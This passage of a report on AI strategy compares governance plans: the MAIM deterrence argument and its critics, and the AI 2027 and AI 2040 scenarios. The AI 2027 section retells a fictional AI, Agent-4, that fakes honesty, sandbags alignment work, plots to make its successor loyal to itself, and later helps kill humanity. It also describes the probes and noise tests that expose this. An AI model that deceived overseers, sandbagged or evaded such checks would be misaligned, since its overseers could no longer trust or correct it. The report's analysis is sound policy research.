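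Martin and colleagues drew the chart for readers with no prior preference among the strategies. They admit that this is unrealistic, but they want to isolate the effect of the two axes. The chart therefore shows only how far a preference should shift. Someone who strongly opposes Strategic Advantage because it could start a world war should oppose it somewhat less if alignment is easy and AI is near, but may still reject it.

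### The missing lead

The paper acknowledges that Strategic Advantage only works for a country that can get ahead and stay there. It says there must be a meaningful gap between the leading project and the others, and warns that a project whose rivals did better than expected would be under intense pressure to neglect safety. Martin also told a reader that the strategy is favored only if you expect to win the arms race.

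But the chart leaves out lead size. Two countries that both expect easy alignment and transformative AI in three years fall in the same cell and get the same advice, even if one is two years ahead of its nearest rival and the other is two months ahead. Yet Aschenbrenner himself thought the second country would have no margin for safety. A country two years behind would also fall in that cell, and a race would be a poor choice for it.

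Lead size also affects the other strategies. Cooperative Development needs a gap between responsible and irresponsible developers, so that defenses can spread before dangerous systems do. The paper discusses how easily AI technology spreads, which partly determines how long a lead lasts. If laggards can always catch up, no state gains a lasting advantage and ordinary deterrence might keep the peace. If technology spreads slowly compared with the takeoff, large gaps open, the pressure to race grows, and binding agreements become more necessary. A third axis for lead size could have shown these effects.

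### Choosing without knowing the cell

Each cell of the chart shows the best strategy for someone who is certain about both axes, which nobody is. One reader objected that this biases the chart against a moratorium. The reader argued that a catastrophe from misaligned AI would be so much worse than a delay that even a modest chance of alignment being hard should favor a moratorium, unless the moratorium was likely to prevent safe AI forever. The reader added that Strategic Advantage requires confidence about several things at once, including that your side will win and that its victory would be better for the world than a rival's.

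Martin replied that a moratorium has drawbacks besides delay. If an attempt failed after careful developers had lost their lead, someone else could build misaligned AI that those developers might have defended against. If alignment is feasible, a half-successful moratorium is the worst outcome. A moratorium is also less likely to be adopted than the other two strategies. But Martin accepted the central point and agreed that a model with full probabilities would probably make a moratorium look better than the chart does, especially if short timelines or hard alignment were reasonably likely.

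A calculation with invented numbers shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose a catastrophe means a loss of 100 points and a successful moratorium means a loss of 5, because it delays benefits. Cooperative Development leads to catastrophe if alignment is hard and no loss if it is easy. A failed moratorium also leads to catastrophe if alignment is hard, and it carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe even if alignment is easy, because the careful developers have fallen behind.

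| Chance that alignment is hard | Expected loss from cooperation | Expected loss from a failed moratorium | Chance of success a moratorium needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 19 | 64% |
| 30% | 30 | 37 | 22% |

At a 10 percent chance of hard alignment, a moratorium that was certain to hold would halve the expected loss, which supports the objection. But attempting one is worthwhile only if it has at least a 64 percent chance of success, which supports the reply. If the chance of hard alignment is 30 percent, the attempt needs only a 22 percent chance of success. The choice therefore depends on how feasible a moratorium is, which the chart leaves out.

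On Strategic Advantage, Martin answered that all three plans have enormous downsides, so a massive risk does not disqualify any of them. Martin thinks American control of AI would be better than control by the Chinese Communist Party, but does not think this alone comes close to justifying a race. Martin considers it more important to compare centralized development under any government with a world where malicious people can get transformative AI. This only partly answers the reader, because if the winning government is itself malicious, centralization has not kept the technology from malicious people.

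### Switching strategies

A government that picks the wrong strategy may be able to change it later. Martin and colleagues compare how hard the main switches would be:

| From | To | How feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Development | Moratorium | Fairly straightforward: tighten the rules step by step |
| Cooperative Development | Strategic Advantage | Possible |
| Strategic Advantage | Either of the others | Very difficult, because racing destroys trust |
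| Moratorium | Cooperative Development | Perhaps possible, but risks a hardware overhang |
| Moratorium | Strategic Advantage | Seems infeasible |

For this reason, Convergence Analysis suggests Cooperative Development as the default under uncertainty, where circumstances allow it. Suppose a government believes alignment difficulty is at level 6, with ten years to go, and discovers three years later that it is at level 8. If the government has been cooperating, it can turn existing inspections and limits into a moratorium, but if it has been racing, it must ask the rivals it tried to defeat to trust it. Strategic Advantage might look slightly better under the original estimates and still be the worse choice, because it is so hard to switch away from.

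How hard it is to change course is therefore another strategic variable, one missing from the 18 on the checklist. It depends on the state of the world as well as on the strategy. A country can switch from cooperation to a race only while it still has a lead, and years of sharing technology or obeying strict rules may erode that lead. A rival's actions can also remove the option, as when the first Soviet nuclear test ended the American monopoly in 1949.

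Leaving a moratorium may be harder than the paper suggests. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that governments would extend a temporary halt by default, since nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe, and the proof might take decades or longer. Ending the halt could also make capabilities jump almost overnight, because chips would have improved in the meantime. A longer moratorium could lead to a larger jump, unless it also restricts hardware. Martin and colleagues suggest lifting restrictions gradually.

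Governments could make it easier to switch to a moratorium by agreeing in advance on when to do so. A treaty might start one automatically when, for example, AI can fully replace human scientists or an unaligned system first deliberately kills someone. Countries would then not have to negotiate during a crisis. The treaty would still need a trigger that everyone can recognize and that comes early enough to leave time for a halt.

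### Grades

The chart and the text around it deserve separate grades, because the text varies many conditions that the chart does not.

| Variable | Chart | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Lead size | Fixed: the race is winnable | Fixed: a Western project can lead |
| Takeoff speed | Fixed: follows timelines | Axis |
| Offense–defense balance | Fixed: follows both axes | Axis |
| Timelines | Axis | Axis |
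| Alignment difficulty | Axis | Axis |
| Number of near-peer developers | Absent | Mentioned |
| Ease of copying or theft | Absent | Axis, as the spread of technology |
| Verification capacity | Fixed: a moratorium is feasible | Axis |
| The rival's intentions | Fixed: good faith is possible | Axis |
| The leader's trustworthiness | Fixed: no prior distrust | Axis |
| Warning shots | Fixed: they can lead to coordination | Axis, as triggers |
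| Public consent | Absent | Mentioned, as public opinion |
| Government control over developers | Absent | Mentioned, as part of each strategy |
| Allies and third countries | Absent | Mentioned |
| Capital and energy | Absent | Mentioned, mainly as hardware |
| Economic disruption | Absent | Mentioned |
| Political will | Fixed: enough for any strategy | Mentioned, as feasibility |
| AI systems as actors | Absent | Mentioned, as a hazard |

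Government control is an axis for Aschenbrenner but not for Martin and colleagues, who treat nationalization as an action taken under a strategy. The leader's trustworthiness counts as an axis in the text because they favor a moratorium if no country's military and security leaders can be trusted with a national project. They don't propose a way to determine whether any can be trusted.

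## Superintelligence Strategy and deterrence by sabotage

Martin and colleagues treated a race, a moratorium and cooperation as strategies that suit different conditions. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, rejects both a race for monopoly and a voluntary moratorium. It argues that a race would provoke sabotage, and that a moratorium meant to begin when AI develops hazardous capabilities would collapse because militaries want those capabilities. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

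*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that great powers deter one another from seeking dominance through AI, keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists (nonproliferation), and use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces (competitiveness).

### How the deterrence is supposed to work

Hendrycks and colleagues call the deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared attack because the other could still strike back. The argument has five steps:

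1. A state that alone had superintelligence might be able to defeat even a nuclear power.
2. Its rivals would see this as a threat to their survival.
3. They can find out that the project is under way.
4. They can disrupt it far more cheaply than its owner can protect it.
5. The owner expects them to do so and therefore has little to gain from trying.

Step 2 holds whether or not the owner can control its AI. If the owner keeps control, it can dominate its rivals, and if the owner loses control, the AI endangers the rivals as well as the owner. A rival therefore has a reason to intervene even if it doesn't know how hard alignment is.

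Sabotage can start covertly, with spies finding out how a project works, insiders tampering with its training data, and hackers degrading the training so that the finished AI performs badly. If that fails, a rival can openly attack data centers' cooling systems or nearby power plants with cyberweapons. It can then escalate to missile strikes on the data centers, and after that to threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes will probably be unnecessary.

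Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that under MAIM a state acts preemptively to stop a project it fears, as the United States has done with Iran's nuclear program, whereas nuclear deterrence under MAD relies on retaliation after an attack. The threat works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, because the owner loses the project either way. MAIM also needs to last only some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

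MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation, and its proponents have given two timings for the forecast. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as the situation AI superpowers are already in. But *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which the same three men wrote for TIME, says the world "may soon enter" such a standoff, and that it would become the default as nations recognized the possibility. The later date is easier to defend, since a threat can't deter a government that hasn't thought of it.

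### Visibility, vulnerability, credibility and escalation

Bostrom, like Katzke and Futerman, counted an attack on the leader among the dangers of a race. Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of such an attack to keep the peace. This requires four conditions that the checklist doesn't list separately.

Visibility is how early and how accurately rivals can tell what a project is doing, with or without an agreement to verify.

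Vulnerability is the cost of disrupting a project relative to the cost of protecting it. Building a project underground would delay it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it could also cost several hundred billion dollars, and the owner would struggle to replace the chips later. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

Some of the milder attacks may be less effective than they look. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports that on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events that cut them off from the grid. The paper is about how American authorities could shut down an AI at home, but backup power would pose the same problem for a foreign saboteur who attacked a power plant.

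Credibility is whether the project's owner believes a rival would really act. It depends on the rival's weapons and willingness to risk war.

Escalation control is the ability to keep limited sabotage from growing into a war. Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

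A government can influence all four, but an action that improves one can worsen another. If it hides a project underground, rivals can do less harm to it, but they may see the concealment as proof of a bid for dominance and attack during construction. The tight security that Aschenbrenner wanted would therefore be destabilizing under MAIM.

### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* is aimed at terrorists, who can't be deterred the way states can. The paper borrows from the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It proposes licensing sales of advanced AI chips, tracking the chips much as governments track enriched uranium, and building in features that disable a chip outside its permitted location. Laboratories would protect model weights from theft, and models would have safeguards against dangerous requests. The framework includes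 a technology's offense–defense balance as a variable because the amount of control the technology needs depends on it.

The advice on competitiveness in Superintelligence Strategy focuses heavily on chip supply. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a Chinese invasion could cut off American access to them. The paper therefore recommends building more chip factories in the United States. It also recommends that armies secure their supply of drones, and it proposes legal duties for AI agents, which are systems that act on someone's behalf.

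*Superintelligence Strategy* covers false information and job losses from automation in its section on political stability, and it discusses how to share the wealth if AI replaces many workers. But its deterrence argument doesn't account for unrest. A government facing mass unemployment might have trouble convincing voters that it should leave its data centers open to foreign attack.

Competitiveness and deterrence can also conflict. New factories and export controls could lengthen the American lead, and a long lead gives China a reason for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that superpowers won't accept a large disadvantage in AI, but they don't quantify "large".

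### Seeing the threat in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold says he thinks the weakest part of the argument is the assumption that states can see each other's progress. He accepts that they can count chips and data centers, but doubts that this reveals how close a project is to superintelligence. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much, and satellites can't photograph them. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheaply trained R1 model in January 2025.

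A state could therefore sabotage a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and sabotage what turns out to be a national cloud-computing service, or it might miss a new algorithm and do nothing until China has superintelligence. Arnold adds that the work is spread over many laboratories, some with several sites, and that a spy who watches a project may also be stealing from it. Each country would also have a reason to spread false information about its progress.

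Nuclear weapons were easier to detect than superintelligence would be, because a training run would leave no radioactive dust. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how Western weather aircraft collected such dust on paper filters after the first Soviet test. Even then, some American officials refused to believe that their monopoly was over without further evidence.

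Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes every race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also expect the threat of sabotage to improve visibility, because states need a strong reason to accept inspections and deterrence provides one. The first point is right, since China would fear a secret American project even if nobody had written about MAIM. But it doesn't address Arnold's worry about mistakes, because a government that has planned and rehearsed sabotage can act on a false alarm more quickly than one that hasn't. The second point rests on the hope that inspections will be working before the first serious alarm.

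### Would the threat deter anyone?

Shortly after the paper came out, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raised broader doubts. It questions whether either country could carry out the threat, when it would do so, and whether the other would give in. Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their main objections. Neither country, it argues, can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for starting one. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

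Strategists disagree about how many targets a saboteur would need to hit. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that frontier training takes place in a few enormous data centers, so a rival could stop it with a few attacks. Mazarr assumes that a country can move the work among hundreds of sites, in which case the same attacks would achieve little.

Rehman and colleagues also point out that a state that gives up its AI program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, so it might as well keep going and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be aimed at particularly risky methods, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. A state that avoided the forbidden method could then keep its ordinary AI industry, so it would have something to lose. Even a state determined to race would have to divert money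 from research to protection.

This answer works if outsiders can distinguish a recursion from ordinary use of AI in research. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Rivals must be able to monitor and communicate the red line, and the forbidden outcome must be impossible to reach without crossing it. The deterring state needs credible weapons and a credible will to use them, and the harm it threatens must outweigh what the other side could gain. The other side must also respond to costs and benefits. MIRI concludes that MAIM in its current form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

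Hendrycks and Khoja argue that red lines don't have to be precise. They write that American generals have suggested a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and that no rival seems eager to test the threshold. But a cyberattack that causes a blackout is easy to notice, and so is a large-scale military attack, the event at issue in MIRI's own example of deliberate ambiguity, American policy on Taiwan. With AI, a government might be unsure both how its rival will respond and whether the line has been crossed. Talks between the two countries could reduce doubt about the response, but only inspections or very good spies could reduce doubt about whether the line has been crossed.

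### From a year's warning to a month's

Warning time is the interval between a rival's first serious suspicion and the point when it can no longer stop the project. It depends on visibility and takeoff speed. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much warning time matters.

Suppose a state thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival's new data center is part of a bid for dominance. The state would lose 100 points if it were dominated. A missile strike would reliably stop the project, but the state would lose 30 points because the strike could start a war. The state also has two slower options, spying and sabotage. Spies would take four months to find out for certain what the project is. If it is a bid for dominance, hackers could then use what the spies learned to sabotage it. Sabotage would take another four months and work half the time, with a loss of 5 points.

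With a year's warning, the state investigates first. In 60 percent of cases it finds that the alarm was false and loses nothing. In the other 40 percent it tries covert sabotage and orders a strike only if that fails. The expected loss is 0.4 × (5 + 0.5 × 30) = 8 points.

With six months, it has time to investigate but not to try covert sabotage as well. With one month, it can only strike or wait. Waiting has an expected loss of 40 points (0.4 × 100), so it strikes.

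| Warning time | Best plan | Expected loss | Chance of a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Investigate, sabotage covertly, strike as a last resort | 8 | 20% |
| 6 months | Investigate, then strike if the suspicion is correct | 12 | 40% |
| 1 month | Strike at once | 30 | 100% |

In the last case, six strikes out of ten would hit a harmless project. The state would attack on any suspicion above 30 percent, which is the hair trigger the RAND analysts fear. Its rival, knowing this, has a reason to hide or protect even its commercial data centers, which would shorten the warning time further.

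The result changes again if a strike might fail. With one month's warning and a 50 percent chance of success, the expected loss from attacking is 30 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 50 points, which is worse than waiting. Attacking is better only if the strike has more than a 75 percent chance of success. So when warning is short, a country that can strike effectively has a strong incentive to attack, while a country that can't has no good option and its threats are hard to believe.

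The dispute over warning time is therefore central. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that an intelligence recursion could lead to superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if the start of a recursion proved too late to act. For example, a treaty limit on the size of training runs might restore several months of warning, but it would also restrict ordinary AI work much more.

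### Delaney's three claims

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives the clearest account of how the parts of the argument fit together. Oscar Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China considers sabotage. The forecast then rests on three claims, to which Delaney assigns rough probabilities:

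- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- If that happens, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

The main reason to doubt the first claim is that even a superintelligence might be unable to disarm a nuclear power. Governments can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would still risk terrible retaliation. Chinese experts may also fail to foresee what American AI will be able to do, even if Chinese spies know exactly what the laboratories are building.

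On the second claim, Delaney doubts that China would trust an American promise of restraint. But China would fear retaliation, and the United States could expand its training runs so gradually that no single step seemed worth a war. China might also hope to catch up by copying.

The third claim depends on what Americans want. Delaney expects voters to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and thinks China would probably agree to slow its own AI in return. But American leaders might be afraid of looking weak. They might also think China was bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" came to little.

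Multiplying the three figures gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage or the threat of it will hold back American AI. The figures are personal judgments, but the calculation shows that the forecast is demanding, because all three conditions must hold. Even if China were certain to act once it felt threatened, the chance would be only 42 percent.

MAIM works best if takeoff lasts months or years. If takeoff is much faster, China may not notice in time, and if it is much slower, China can keep up and has no reason to attack. Delaney and Peter Wildeford had earlier made a similar case in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Among other things, they doubted whether a country could gain a decisive advantage when its rival was only months behind. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn those months into an enormous gap, which is Bostrom's argument about progress after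 the crossover.

Delaney's second conclusion is about whether MAIM would be good, which doesn't depend on the 25 percent figure. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause should want the United States to be stopped, even at some risk of war. Someone who thinks alignment is likely to succeed without one, and that nuclear war would be much worse than American dominance, should want China to hold back. The value of a future shared with China also matters, though that is mostly a question of goals.

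The two views lead to opposite policies. Supporters of MAIM should build data centers in remote places and avoid the highest level of security, so that other states can see what is happening. Supporters of an American race should protect data centers, spread training over many sites and promise severe retaliation for sabotage. Delaney finds that both groups should still fund research on verification and alignment, so funding this research is the safest recommendation for a government that can't decide between the two views.

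### From sabotage to resilience

The RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence gathering, and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. They would also make their societies better able to withstand AI-enabled attacks and accidents. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

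These proposals disagree with Superintelligence Strategy about whether AI projects should be vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want large projects to remain exposed, because they see a protected project as the threat. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and protecting AI infrastructure, so that nobody can hope to win by striking first. He argues that this is the real lesson of the Cold War, when peace depended on weapons that could survive an attack.

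Their disagreement is mainly about takeoff speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so no country will have a sudden chance to dominate the rest. New drugs and weapons will still need testing and production, which will slow progress further. If he is right, sabotage would risk a war to prevent something that won't happen. But if recursive self-improvement produces a sudden leap, the dispersed and protected data centers he recommends would make it much harder to stop. Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold could change his conclusion. He doesn't explain how two countries that had both followed his advice would reassure each other.

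Other work, including the *AI 2040* scenario, has kept the idea of mutual vulnerability. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* extends MAIM to more states. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. That is close to the outcome Hendrycks and colleagues want, but whether the two countries need a threat of sabotage to get there remains an open question.

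### Grades

The grades in the table apply to all of *Superintelligence Strategy*, including its sections on nonproliferation and competitiveness. The last four rows are the variables the paper adds.

| Variable | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Lead size | Axis: a large lead provokes sabotage |
| Takeoff speed | Fixed: fast enough to dominate, slow enough to stop |
| Offense–defense balance | Axis |
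| Timelines | Fixed: soon enough to prepare now |
| Alignment difficulty | Mentioned: rivals are in danger either way |
| Number of near-peer developers | Fixed: a few great powers |
| Ease of copying or theft | Fixed: states can spy on laboratories |
| Verification capacity | Axis: inspections allow firmer agreements |
| The rival's intentions | Axis: a bid for dominance or ordinary use |
| The leader's trustworthiness | Fixed: rivals trust nobody with a monopoly |
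| Warning shots | Absent |
| Public consent | Absent |
| Government control over developers | Mentioned |
| Allies and third countries | Mentioned, mainly Taiwan |
| Capital and energy | Fixed: AI needs scarce chips and huge data centers |
| Economic disruption | Mentioned |
| Political will | Fixed: states will act on the threat |
| AI systems as actors | Mentioned, as agents with legal duties |
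| Visibility | Fixed: rivals can see a major project |
| Vulnerability | Fixed: sabotage is cheaper than protection |
| Credibility | Fixed: the owner believes the threat |
| Escalation control | Axis: clear ladders and remote sites reduce the risk of war |

The grade for alignment difficulty is debatable, because Hendrycks and colleagues take loss of control very seriously and the risk strengthens their case for stopping a recursion. But their argument for deterrence would hold even if alignment turned out to be easy, since rivals would still fear domination.

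"Superintelligence Strategy" mostly assumes that states can detect rival AI projects, sabotage them and credibly threaten to do so. Its critics ask what happens if these assumptions fail, in which case the paper's advice can reverse. A government considering Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would need to estimate how many months of warning its intelligence services could give and how many sites it would have to disable to stop a rival's training.

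## AI 2027 and AI 2040

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on rivals being able to sabotage a dangerous AI project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published a month later, describes a scenario in which sabotage fails. China steals an American model, and the US President responds with cyberattacks on China's leading AI company. The attacks do little damage because the company has already cut its main data center off from outside networks.

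*AI 2027* is a forecast, while the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by mostly the same people, is a recommendation. They make similar assumptions about technology and differ mainly in how they treat politics. In *AI 2027*, the future depends on one committee vote. *AI 2040* compares several plans that require different amounts of effort from governments and companies, and recommends one of the most demanding.

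### The race in *AI 2027*

AI 2027 follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain uses its AI mainly to speed up its own research. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the effect with a multiplier, which is how many times faster the company improves its algorithms than it would without AI help. They put dates on what Bostrom calls the crossover, with a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 25 by August and 50 in September.

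The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, so AI as a whole improves more slowly than the multiplier suggests. Better algorithms account for only about half of past progress and more computing power for the rest, so a multiplier of 4 roughly doubles the overall rate. AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and they are always short of it. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 in September 2027. Each copy is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast, but because computing power is scarce, together they speed up algorithmic progress only 50-fold.

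In AI 2027, the size of OpenBrain's lead matters as much to the plot as research speed. At the start, the other companies are 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain, and in mid-2026 the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind. DeepCent has too few chips to catch up on its own, so in February 2027 Chinese spies and hackers steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2. By August, DeepCent is only two months behind, with half of OpenBrain's computing power.

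After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centers, so China cannot steal again and has to train its own models. In August, China's multiplier is 10 and OpenBrain's is 25, so China's leaders expect to fall further behind. They approach American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success.

Aschenbrenner thought a country with a two-month lead would have no margin for safety. *AI 2027* gives the United States a two-month lead and then a reason to slow down. This lead is larger than it sounds because, when algorithmic progress is 50 times faster, two months of work equal more than eight years at the old rate.

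### One vote, two endings

In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain trains an AI called Agent-4 mostly to succeed at hard tasks, and can check its honesty only on questions with clear answers. Agent-4 learns to appear honest while pursuing other goals, and plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4.

In AI 2027, an older model, Agent-3, notices that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to them. Noise should make their work worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 has been doing the tasks badly on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to.

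In *AI 2027*, the safety team writes a memo, and a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times* in October. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The researchers who are worried about Agent-4 ask the committee to stop using it. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind.

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending. Everything before the vote is the same, so the endings differ because two of the ten members vote differently.

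If the race continues, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs without changing Agent-4's goals. In November, China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and the President refuses because the United States is winning. American and Chinese AIs later design a peace agreement that serves the AIs' own interests. In mid-2030, the AI they created to replace themselves kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

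The AIs are therefore parties to the most important bargain in the story. Bostrom also worried about machines with goals of their own, but Aschenbrenner and several later writers mention such machines only as a hazard.

This report's checklist counts the committee's vote on whether to slow down as a matter of political will, because the lead, the evidence and the hostile public are the same in both endings. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment, but the committee in the race ending faces the same pressure and has read the same memo.

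### What the slowdown needs

After voting to slow down, the committee cuts the link through which the copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts. Researchers question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot without being noticed. It is also much less useful, with a multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70. By December, DeepCent has caught up.

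OpenBrain has now used up its whole lead. The President invokes the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry. He shuts down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, with their leaders' agreement. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, while DeepCent has 10 percent. The added hardware puts OpenBrain ahead again by February 2028.

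This usefully corrects frameworks that measure a lead only in months. A country with a given lead can safely lose a few months if it has far more chips than its rival, but not if it has no spare chips. In the story, the advantage in chips also depends on whether the President can merge the companies quickly.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, doubts the slowdown ending, with good reason. In October 2027 the committee votes to slow down, and by January OpenBrain has an AI that is both readable and aligned. Three months is very little time for a field with no agreed methods. If the work took a year, DeepCent might build a superintelligence first.

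Kokotajlo and colleagues concede it is "very plausible" that nobody would catch an AI scheming as Agent-4 does, and they warn that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. They wrote the race ending first and added the slowdown ending to also show a more hopeful outcome.

Even the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* leaves a few executives and officials in charge of superintelligence. Some of them fantasize about taking over the world but hold back, partly because they don't trust their allies and partly because an AI with readable thoughts would have trouble hiding a secret loyalty. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project summarizes *AI 2027* as predicting "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", so it no longer presents either ending as a success.

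### Do the defenders get the new technology too?

On his website, Vitalik Buterin, who prefers private defensive technology, objects to the race ending of *AI 2027*. He argues that the scenario gives extraordinary technology to the attacker but not to the defenders. People have cures for most diseases by 2029, yet a year later they have no protection against a dozen engineered pathogens. In his view, a society with that much medical skill should also be better at detecting infections, filtering air and making vaccines.

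The story gives a partial answer. By 2030, the defenders get nearly all their advanced technology from the attacker. The same AIs design the medicines, run the factories and advise both governments, and they have no reason to build a defense against themselves. No one else has an AI good enough to check their work.

This answer assumes that the other developers have fallen too far behind to catch up. If several independent companies had AI almost as good as the leader's, they could sell defenses that the leader didn't design. *AI 2027* begins with such companies only months behind, but they soon play little part in its race ending. Buterin's objection about defense is therefore also about how many developers are close to the leader. In *AI 2040*, dozens of companies catch up with the leader, which is somewhat closer to his position.

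### How the forecast was made and how it has done

Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play the people and organizations involved in a crisis. More than 100 people also commented on drafts. The team wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and restarted from the beginning many times.

This method is good at exposing steps that don't follow from one another but less good at showing which variables matter, because the story changes only one of them. For example, *AI 2027* could have included a third branch to test whether the committee would vote differently if the theft had failed and DeepCent were still six months behind.

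The year in *AI 2027*'s title was the team's single most likely date for AGI, and their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that actual progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75 percent on preliminary data. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

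The individual results vary:

- The scenario had AI scoring 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems. The best real score was 74.5 percent.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation was well behind.
- The length of coding tasks that AI can do grew at 1.04 times the pace of one version of the scenario's model. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph that the team had published, which contained an error.
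- AI was speeding up research less than predicted, mainly because the team had overestimated the effect in early 2025.

The last result matters most for strategy because the events in the scenario depend on the research multiplier. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 at 65 percent of the predicted pace, and between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028 at 75 percent. They expect slower growth in computing power and staff to delay this transition, and their adjusted estimate in February was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

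The grading covers 2025, before the story's theft, memo and vote, so it provides evidence about timelines but little about whether leaders would act as they do in the story. Slower AI progress could help leaders by giving governments more time to prepare, but it would also give China more time to steal a model.

### Political will on a scale

The two endings of *AI 2027* treat political will as either present or absent. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, treated it as a matter of degree. He ranked five plans by how much political will they require, with Plan E requiring the least, and estimated how much time each would provide for safety work. *AI 2040* keeps the labels A through D and adds Plan S, for a shutdown.

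| Plan | Who has to act, for Greenblatt | Time for safety work | Version in *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments, in close cooperation | 10 years | A deal between the United States and China |
| B | The American government | 1–3 years | The United States sabotages its rivals |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | The leader spends its lead on safety |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little | The race continues under light regulation |
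| S | Not on his scale | Not on his scale | Countries shut down large-scale AI research |

Greenblatt's scale measures how much time someone is willing to secure and use for safety, whereas Bostrom and Aschenbrenner mostly ask how far ahead the front-runner is. A company that was nine months ahead but used none of that time for safety would be following Plan D. Two governments with no lead over each other could still have ten years if they had agreed not to race.

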